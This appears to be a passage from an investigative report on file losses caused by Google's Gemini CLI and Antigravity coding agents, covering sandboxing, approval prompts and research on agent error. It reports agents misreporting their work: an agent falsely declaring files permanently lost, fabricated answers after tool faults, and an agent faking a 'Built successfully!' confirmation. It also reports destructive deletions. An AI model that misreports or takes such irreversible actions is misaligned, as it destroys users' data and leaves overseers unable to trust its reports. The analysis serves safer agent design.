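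Gupta's session involved no attacker and no hidden commands. If he kept the default settings, he had already approved every command, and the patched program would have shown him the same approval prompts and moved the files to the same place. The OECD dated its entry 25 July, the day Google released the patch, which may explain why two unrelated problems were reported as one.

### What became of the two products

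Gemini CLI no longer works with free accounts, whose users Google tried to attract in 2025. Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* on 19 May that the program would stop serving free users and subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra on 18 June. Organizations with Standard or Enterprise licenses for Gemini Code Assist, Google's paid coding service, kept their access, as did anyone with a paid API key, which lets a program charge its requests to an account. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* directs the other users to Antigravity.

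Antigravity CLI replaces Gemini CLI in the terminal. Lyalin and Mullen said Google was switching because users now needed several agents working together and Google could serve them best with a single product. They did not give lost files as a reason. The new program uses the same harness as the Antigravity desktop application, so improvements to the core agent reach both, as would any fault in the harness.

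Google wrote Antigravity CLI in Go, so the change does affect the suspected cause of Gupta's trouble, which was how Node.js handled quotation marks. Go has its own difficulties with `cmd /c`, though, so the switch doesn't guarantee correct quoting. Of the changes to either product, Gemini CLI's move from cmd.exe to PowerShell comes closest to addressing the likely cause of an incident.

"Antigravity" now refers to a family of products. According to Google, the name on its own means a standalone application for managing several agents at once. The code editor that Tassos used continues as Antigravity IDE. There are also extensions for other editors and a kit for building the agent into other software. Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists the main application at version 2.31.0 on 9 November 2026.

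### Approval prompts

Google's advice on approvals became more cautious. It first recommended "Agent-assisted development", as did the software company Altamira. Google's later Antigravity IDE tutorial favors the review-driven option, under which Tassos would have seen the `rmdir` command before it ran. The tutorial only offers advice, however, and the installer's default is still unclear.

Antigravity CLI seems to ask for permission by default. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, a guide recent enough to use a Gemini 3.8 model, shows "Tool Permission" set to "request-review" in the settings menu. The program also asks whether the user trusts a folder before it reads, edits or runs anything there. The question includes the folder's full path, so someone who had started the agent in `C:\` by mistake, as a forum user apparently did with Gemini CLI in August 2025, would have a chance to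 notice. Once the user agrees, though, the agent can work in that folder, and the trust check does nothing to limit any damage it does there.

According to the reply to Erick_Joseph, version 2.1.1 (released on 22 June 2026) treats folders such as `.cache` and `.vscode` as sensitive, and in strict mode the agent must ask before touching them. This would not necessarily have helped Tassos, because the folder he wanted to clear may have had a different name, such as `.vite`, and he had already agreed to delete it.

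A change to Antigravity CLI is more closely related to known losses. Google added `.git` to the sandbox's list of dangerous paths to prevent "unauthorized or destructive repository modifications", according to the release note copied in NewReleases' *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.0.9*. Gemini CLI users had reported losing project history, so the change at least addresses the right kind of damage. The note does not connect the change to any report, and it is unclear whether the rule would cover `.git.bak`, the folder an agent deleted in issue 19729.

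Users can still turn off most of these protections. When x43 complained of too many prompts in *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, an apparent staff member explained how to remove them. The steps included choosing "Full access", setting terminal commands to "Always Proceed", and entering an asterisk, which matches everything, in a list called "Commands Outside Sandbox". "Always Proceed" describes the setting more clearly than "Turbo" does, but a user who followed all these steps would be about as exposed as Tassos was.

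The interface changed again in the autumn. Releasebot lists 15 releases between 7 October and 9 November 2026. One added a permissions picker to the box where the user types, which makes a risky setting easier to find and change. Another grouped the agent's file edits, file reads and terminal commands into one collapsible row, which tidies the conversation but may make a bad command easier to miss. A release on 9 November made the agent that controls the web browser ask before downloading a file. None of the headlines mentions deleted files, but the releases contained about 145 fixes that the headlines do not describe individually.

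### Sandboxing came to Windows last

A sandbox would have helped Tassos more than another prompt, because it can restrict what a command does even when the user has misread the command. When Google first added one to Antigravity, it worked only on macOS and was off by default, according to the documentation quoted by the blogger DeepakNess. Google said Linux support would come soon. DeepakNess welcomed the feature because he thought it protected everything outside the current folder, but later called it "annoying as hell" because it kept asking him to run a command himself.

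Google probably started with macOS because it already includes Seatbelt, a sandboxing system that Antigravity could use, whereas Windows offered nothing as convenient. Both Gupta and Tassos used Windows, which makes it less likely that Google built the sandbox in response to Tassos's loss.

Windows users first encountered the new feature as a bug, because Antigravity tried to run the macOS sandbox program on their computers. A user in *[BUG] Windows* traced the problem to strict mode, which he had turned on. In *[Bug] Error executing cascade step*, another user reported that Antigravity had stopped running commands as of version 1.21.6 because "sandboxing is not supported on Windows". That user had to run each command by hand and paste the result back for the agent. These users had a good reason to switch off strict mode, the most cautious setting available.

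Antigravity had a Windows sandbox by about the middle of 2026. *Antigravity breaks Discord and system permissions*, written after Google's developer conference that May, reports that Antigravity had changed the permissions on a folder where Windows keeps many installed programs. The change involved AppContainer, a Windows feature that restricts which files a program can use, and the user who posted the report blamed it for crashes in the chat program Discord. *[CRITICAL][BUG] Gemini in Sandbox Fails to Run or Acess env Variables*, from a user of Antigravity IDE 2.0.4, describes similar damage and says the sandboxed agent could not run even trivial commands. Both reports give users' own diagnoses. Google was also working on the Windows sandbox, and a release note copied in NewReleases' *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.0.7* lists repairs to its network connections.

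If the Windows sandbox works as intended, it should stop an accident like Tassos's. According to the reply to x43, "Sandboxed" mode still requires a review for anything that touches files outside the trusted folders. A deletion aimed at `D:\` would need a review if Tassos had trusted only his project folder. This rule would not protect files inside the project.

Sandboxing is not on by default everywhere. Google shows "Sandbox Mode" set to off in Antigravity CLI. The same menu has "Non-Workspace Access" set to off, but that may not stop shell commands from reaching files outside the project. The equivalent limit in Antigravity did not cover shell commands in 2025, and Google may not have widened it since.

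The desktop application had trouble showing which mode was active. In *Antigravity 2.0.3*, users complained that the security setting returned to "Full Access" each time they reopened the menu. One of them checked the saved settings and found that the program had kept the stricter choice but was displaying the wrong one. A display error is much less serious than losing the setting, but users couldn't tell from the menu which had happened.

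Gemini CLI had offered sandboxes since 2025. Agent Safehouse's *Sandbox Analysis Report* (2026) found three kinds in Gemini CLI's code that February: Seatbelt on macOS, and the container programs Docker and Podman. A Windows user therefore had to install Docker or Podman to use a sandbox. If Gupta had used one, his commands would have run in a Linux shell, where the suspected cmd.exe fault could not occur.

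Moving files inside a container can create a different risk. The container has its own temporary storage, and when it is deleted, only folders shared from the host computer survive. If Gupta's agent had moved his files to a parent folder that was not shared, they could have disappeared with the container. The Agent Safehouse analysis lists the user's home folder among the shared folders. The home folder normally includes the desktop, so sharing it would avoid this loss, but it would also leave the user's documents exposed to deletion.

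### Undo and checkpoints

Antigravity IDE lets the user choose a point in the chat and undo the changes made since then. In its tutorial, Google presents this as a way to reject code the user doesn't like, but does not say whether it covers changes made by shell commands. In _Z11's case, the feature did nothing after a Python command emptied the files. Tassos could hardly have relied on it to restore a whole drive.

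Gemini CLI's checkpoints were more likely to have helped in Gupta's case. His files started out inside the project folder, so a checkpoint made before the move would have contained copies of them. But the agent moved the files with shell commands, and Google left unclear whether the shell tool triggered a checkpoint. If it did not, turning the feature on might not have saved any of them.

Agent Safehouse found that Gemini CLI still had the feature in February 2026. Lyalin and Mullen did not list it among the most important features that Antigravity CLI had kept, but they named only four and warned that some others would be missing at first.

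| Protection | On by default? | Would it cover a deletion or move through the shell? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts in Antigravity CLI | Apparently | Yes, if the user recognizes the danger |
| Approval prompts in Antigravity IDE | Unclear; Google advises reviewing each step | Yes, if the user recognizes the danger |
| Limit on access outside the project in Antigravity CLI | Apparently | Probably not without the sandbox |
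| Sandbox in Antigravity CLI | Apparently not | Outside the project, yes; inside it, no |
| Sandbox in Gemini CLI | No | Outside the shared folders, yes; inside them, no |
| Undo in Antigravity IDE | Available in the chat | Unclear; it failed in one reported case |
| Checkpoints in Gemini CLI | No, in 2025 | Project files only, and only if a checkpoint exists |

### Whether this was enough

Google has a reasonable defense. Gemini CLI prompted users before running shell commands, and Google warned in the documentation against working without a sandbox. Tassos had turned on Turbo mode. Google later recommended a more cautious setting and built a sandbox that covers Windows, all for a product that people were using for free. If the comment quoting Gupta's correction is accurate, his files were not destroyed, so a public apology for deleting them would have been a mistake.

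The warning that the agent may run dangerous commands is a much stronger defense for Turbo mode than for a quoting fault. It does not prepare users for a harness that changes a safe command after they approve it, which is probably what happened to Gupta. The user in *CRITICAL BUG* also reasonably argued that an agent loses its purpose if someone must audit every line it writes. Google's sandbox addresses this problem better than its approval prompts do, but in Antigravity CLI the prompts appear to be on by default and the sandbox off.

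The default settings matter more as Google seeks more users who aren't programmers. On 9 November 2026, Google added a simpler "Knowledge Work" layout for research, writing and everyday tasks, according to Releasebot.

Google told a newspaper that it was investigating how Tassos's drive was emptied, but it has not publicly explained what happened. Although Google could not be expected to investigate every forum post in public, its silence on this one is harder to defend than the software. Google may have fixed the cause, but nobody outside the company can tell. When a similar report about a C: drive followed in July 2026, readers could not judge whether an old fault had returned or a new one had appeared.

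Google could still answer part of the question with a simple test. Gupta attached his log to a public bug report, and Google has the source code of every version of Gemini CLI. An engineer could run his `mkdir` command in the July 2025 version and see whether the new folder appears in `C:\`.

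## How an unchecked assumption spreads through later commands, and which checks stop it

Gupta lost track of his files over a series of commands that relied on the same mistake, while Tassos, as far as anyone knows, lost the contents of his D: drive to a single command. People often explain coding agents' failures as small errors that build on one another. This explanation fits Gupta's case well but Tassos's poorly, and a precaution that suits one case may be useless in the other.

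### One wrong belief and one wrong command

The agent in Gupta's session assumed that the new folder was next to the test folder. Every move and every later attempt to recover the files depended on that assumption. Gupta assumed the same thing, so he searched the desktop. He later asked models to analyze the session, and their overwrite explanation also depended on this assumption.

The consequences of the mistake grew worse at each step. Just after `mkdir`, only an empty folder was out of place. After the moves, all of Gupta's files were in the wrong location, and after the agent's last message, he thought they were permanently lost.

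A model can also keep acting on a wrong assumption about folders after a user corrects it. In a Hacker News thread, bionhoward described asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to change code in `workspace/crate`. The model kept trying to edit a nonexistent folder called `crate`, apparently because it was treating `workspace` as its current folder, and correcting it did not help. OpenAI's o3 model listed the folders a few times and found the right one.

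The reports about Tassos's drive don't describe a mistake spreading through later commands in this way. The agent ran `rmdir`, and the damage was complete when the command finished, so the size of the loss depended on how much one command could delete. An earlier mistake about the working directory may have produced the bad path, but without the log there is no evidence of one.

### The arithmetic of unnoticed errors

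Suppose each command has a probability *e* of going wrong without anyone noticing, and that errors are independent, so one doesn't make another more likely. The chance that a single command goes right is 1 − *e*, and the chance that *n* commands in a row all go right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The chance of at least one unnoticed error is therefore:

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* at 2% and ten commands, this comes to about 18%. With fifty commands it is about 64%. If checks catch nine errors in ten, *e* falls to 0.2%, and the chance over ten commands falls to about 2%. (The 2% is only an example, since nobody has measured the rate for either of Google's tools.)

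The formula gives the chance of at least one error, but not the number of commands that go wrong afterwards, which depends on how the errors are related. The table compares 1,000 imaginary sessions of ten commands each under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Sessions with an error | Wrong commands in total | Wrong commands per affected session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, *e* = 2% | 183 | 200 | 1.1 |
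| The same, with checks that catch nine in ten | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| After the first error, every later command is wrong too | 183 | 1,037 | 5.7 |
| A fault affects every command in 2% of sessions and none in the rest | 20 | 200 | 10 |

Gupta's session resembles the last two rows more than the first. If the agent was wrong about its location, its later commands repeated the error. If Node.js altered the quoted paths, as the source code suggests, the same fault affected every command with a quoted path. For Tassos, *n* was effectively 1, so the formula adds nothing.

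The nine-in-ten figure also holds only if checks fail purely by chance. A check with the same fault that caused the errors may miss all of them, however often the agent runs it.

Language models also tend to make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes appear in the text they are reading, an effect researchers call self-conditioning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which models looked up numbers in a dictionary and kept a running total. Accuracy on each step declined as the task went on. Errors in the history caused further errors in both small and large models, but this effect disappeared when the models used a "thinking" mode to reason at length before answering.

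*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested ways to reduce the effect of a model's earlier mistakes on its later work. Asking models to verify their own work did not completely remove the effect and used more text per turn. Showing them only the most recent turns worked much better, because fewer old mistakes were visible. But this method suits tasks that don't depend on earlier turns, and Gupta's agent needed its history to have any chance of working out where the files had gone.

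### What agents do with misleading results

Several experiments from 2026 gave agents bad results to see whether they would notice. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks, including managing files, booking travel and trading stocks. In most trials, one tool call went wrong partway through. Three kinds of fault produced an error message, because the call timed out, the tool was no longer available, or the tool rejected an argument name. With the fourth kind, the call appeared to succeed but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number altered by 20 to 60 percent.

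Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparison trials where the call had worked correctly, so some apparent detections may have been false alarms. The type of error message made almost no difference.

The `mkdir` command in Gupta's session was one of the quiet failures. It printed no error, and if it created the folder in `C:\`, the command itself did succeed. To catch the problem, the agent would have had to notice that something was missing from a result that looked normal.

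*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents under conditions closer to those in which coding agents work. The researchers gave four agents real files, databases and a restricted shell, then made tools fail in nine ways across 30 tasks. They compared the final answers from 2,100 runs with the correct ones and found that, depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact.

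| What the agent received | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Corrupted data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| "Permission denied" | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| "Not found" | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| A non-zero exit code | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The figures for partial data may understate the danger, because this fault did not change the output in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

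Kaynar and colleagues found that when a fault was permanent, agents that retried the failing call three or more times gave a false answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. Most of the false answers came from agents that had accepted bad data the first time they saw it. These results are evidence against another explanation the team had considered, that agents invent answers after repeated attempts confuse them.

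Gupta's agent accepted the result of `mkdir` without checking that the folder existed. After repeatedly failing to retrieve the files, it reported that it couldn't find them, then falsely claimed that they were lost.

An agent can notice a problem and still fail to recover from it. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 models by starting them partway through online-shopping tasks, with a history of earlier tool calls. Each of the 167 situations had three versions, with one value in the history either correct, plausibly wrong, or replaced by an obvious failure. Plausibly wrong values cut the success rate roughly in half and did more harm than obvious failures. Some agents did not recognize the error, some recognized it but did not fetch the value again, and some fetched the right value but did not use it.

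These experiments measured wrong answers and unfinished tasks, not destroyed files. The faults in Kraishan's experiments changed what the agent read but left the simulated environment intact, so recovery was easier than it was for Tassos. Most of the models were also small or, by late 2026, several generations old. Still, the results help explain why an agent might continue after a command had run successfully in the wrong place.

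### Warning the agent or withholding the result

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Kraishan added an instruction to check after every tool call whether the result was as expected. For the two related Claude models tested, detection of plausible wrong values barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to invent a value, which reduced false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but did not help with partial data. An agent that hasn't detected a gap in the data has no reason to apply that instruction.

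More reasoning has mixed effects. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But when Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, the reasoning models detected faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points. They changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, and recovered about equally often. Kraishan counted only faults that an agent mentioned, so any that a model detected but didn't mention would have counted as missed.

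Kaynar and colleagues also tried a monitor that combined a stronger model with ordinary code that compared answers with the tools' output. It raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut false ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor ran only after an error appeared, and most runs with partial data produced no error.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) examines whether the model or the harness should decide what to do with a suspicious result. The agents in the study counted records in a catalog of 400, but the catalog sometimes ignored part of the request and returned a plausible but wrong number. Repeating the request returned the same wrong number.

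The harness tested each count with further queries. For example, the number of human samples plus the number of non-human samples must equal the total. If the catalog ignores the filter and returns 400 each time, the sum is 800 instead of 400. The researchers varied what happened next for seven models.

| What happened after a bad count | Wrong answers, on average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
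| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| The harness warned the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| The harness warned the agent, which could answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| The harness withheld the count | 1.7% | 0–4% |

Most agents reported the number despite the warning. Having a second model review each call before it ran hardly helped, and 73.8% of answers were still wrong. Three newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, gave wrong answers 70.2% of the time without protection, so the problem was not limited to weak models. With protection, the rate was 0.5%.

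The improvement came mainly from agents refusing to answer. When a quarter of the tasks had a fault, agents under this system answered 67% of them. For a coding agent, the equivalent harness would stop after a suspicious move and leave the user to fix the problem. That is less convenient than automatic repair, but it would have kept Gupta's agent from continuing to move his files to the missing folder.

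Dip and colleagues list a similar rule for commands that write data, but they did not test it. The harness enforces this read-after-write check, which requires a later read to return what the program wrote.

### Testing the remedies on the two cases

The table applies common precautions to both incidents. The entries are inferences from the reported events, since nobody has rerun either session with these precautions in place.

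| Precaution | Gupta's files | Tassos's drive |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the disk after each command | Yes, if the check didn't share the fault | Too late |
| Stop at any non-zero exit code | Probably, at the failed rename | Too late |
| Work out the full path first | Probably | Only if the check used the path that `rmdir` received |
| Ask the user to approve each command | Probably happened, and did not help | Yes, if the displayed command ended in `d:\` |
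| Confine commands to the project folder | Yes, by refusing the move to `C:\` | Yes, for everything outside the project |
| Keep a checkpoint or backup | Yes, if it included the files | Yes, for the files it included |

Gupta proposed a read-after-write check. On Hacker News, llm_nerd dismissed a related precaution, testing whether a folder exists before creating it, as "just an extra check" because `mkdir` reports an error if it fails. But `mkdir` reports no error when it creates a folder in the wrong place.

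A check should specify the location differently from the command it is checking. A listing that used the same quoted path could also have gone to `C:\` and seemed to confirm the move. The command `dir ..` contains no quotation marks, so it should have listed the real desktop and shown no new folder there. Both results are inferences from the early source code.

A check can also be too narrow. The one in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* covered only the intended folder, so it could not have detected damage anywhere else. Another Hacker News user, vadansky, had an agent that could not get a program to build. The agent ran an `echo` command that printed "Built successfully!" and then took that output as confirmation.

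A rule that stops the agent at any non-zero exit code would probably have ended Gupta's session early. That would have been partly luck, since the first command, the rename, failed for an unrelated reason. If the agent had stopped there and asked what to do, it would not have run `mkdir`. But agents run into harmless errors all the time, and stopping at every one would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. The rule also offers no protection against `rmdir`, which returns its exit code only after it has finished deleting.

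Working out the full path in advance would probably have helped Gupta, because the altered path would have included a drive letter, which would have made it invalid. `mkdir` should then have printed an error instead of silently creating a folder elsewhere. But full paths did not protect the Cursor users, whose commands already contained them. A reliable harness would have to check the path and then do the deletion itself, without passing the text to another shell.

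Approval has the opposite weakness, because the user decides before the command runs and sees only its text. One commenter, flashgordon, reviewed every command in two or three Claude sessions at once and still claimed to work ten times faster. Another, theshrike79, replied that nobody had time for that and preferred to give the agent a separate copy of the code. Careful reading might have saved Tassos's drive, but the text of Gupta's commands contained no errors.

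A sandbox can block a harmful command even if nobody has spotted the mistake behind it. If Gupta's files went to `C:\`, a sandbox limited to the project would have blocked the move and left them where they were. It would also have blocked the agent from creating the folder on the desktop, so the agent would have had to ask Gupta or choose a place inside the project. Another commenter, daxfohl, doubted that a sandbox would have helped because the files had disappeared from inside the project folder, which was a reasonable doubt when people thought the agent had deleted them.

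A monitor that runs during a deletion might limit the damage, while a check that runs afterward can't bring the files back. After an Antigravity agent emptied _Z11's source files, _Z11 asked Google to make the agent stop automatically when many files suddenly shrink or become empty. A similar limit on deletions could have worked in the Cursor case where Windows logged about 210,000 deletions in 41 seconds. At that average rate, a limit of 1,000 would have stopped the command in about a fifth of a second. Clearing a cache can also delete thousands of files, so the monitor would need to check the files' location as well as their number.

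The remaining safeguard is to keep copies. Commenters recommended Git, but SAI_Peregrinus pointed out that an agent can delete the `.git` folder as easily as any other and suggested running the agent under a separate user account. Another user, buserror, automatically sent copies of the work elsewhere at regular intervals. Tassos's backup on another drive was the only precaution known to have saved any of his files, but it would not have helped if the agent had reached that drive too.

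daxfohl wanted a prominent warning before commands that cannot be undone. Such a warning would appear before `rmdir /s /q` but not before most of an agent's actions, so it suits Tassos's case better than a check after every command. Gupta's moves could be undone if someone knew where the files were.

### Whether agents can explain their own failures

After each incident, the agent gave a confident explanation that was at least partly wrong. Gemini CLI wrote that the loss was irreversible, although Gupta reportedly found the files later. Antigravity's agent wrote that the `/q` switch had bypassed the Recycle Bin, but the switch only turns off the confirmation prompt.

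There is good reason to distrust such explanations, because the model has no separate record of the calculations that led to the command. When a user asks why it did something, it generates a plausible continuation of the conversation's text. To demonstrate this, the Hacker News commenter nullc suggested writing a false history in which the model has done something strange, then asking it why. According to nullc, the model will invent a motive, such as testing whether the user was paying attention, even though it never did the thing it is explaining.

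Another commenter, ilikepi, questioned whether rereading could help when the same model had produced the bad result from much the same text. gpm replied that choosing a command and checking its result are different tasks, so a model can choose a bad command and still recognize the mistake afterwards. As an example, gpm described Claude deleting a whole source file while trying to remove one function. Claude then wrote "Oops! I made a mistake" and restored the file without being asked. Its undo command was the wrong one in principle, but it worked because gpm had told Claude to save a version after every command.

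Rereading the log helps with questions about what it contains. An agent can check whether a command printed an error or the harness cut off its output, and gpm had seen failures of both kinds. In Gupta's case, a careful rereading would have shown that `mkdir` reported no error, which should have cast doubt on the claim that it had failed. Rereading probably could not have revealed `C:\`, because the early version of Gemini CLI recorded the original command, not the altered one.

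The experiments on faulty tools give some idea of how well models read logs. Kaynar and colleagues had two Claude models sort 216 runs by type of failure, such as inventing an answer or retrying in a loop. The models chose the same category in only 67% of runs, but they agreed in 94% when comparing the final answers with the correct ones. Neither model was explaining its own behavior, but the results suggest that asking a model a question with a checkable answer is safer than asking it to diagnose a failure.

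Acting on a mistaken diagnosis can cause further trouble. The Hacker News user herbst regularly asked Claude what had gone wrong and had it save the lessons in `CLAUDE.md`, an instruction file that Claude reads in later sessions. This sometimes helped, but Claude became less predictable as the file grew.

Gupta could have tested one part of his agent's explanation, that the files were in an unknown location, by searching the whole C: drive for the name of any missing file. The search would not have depended on the agent's path, working directory or account of what had happened.
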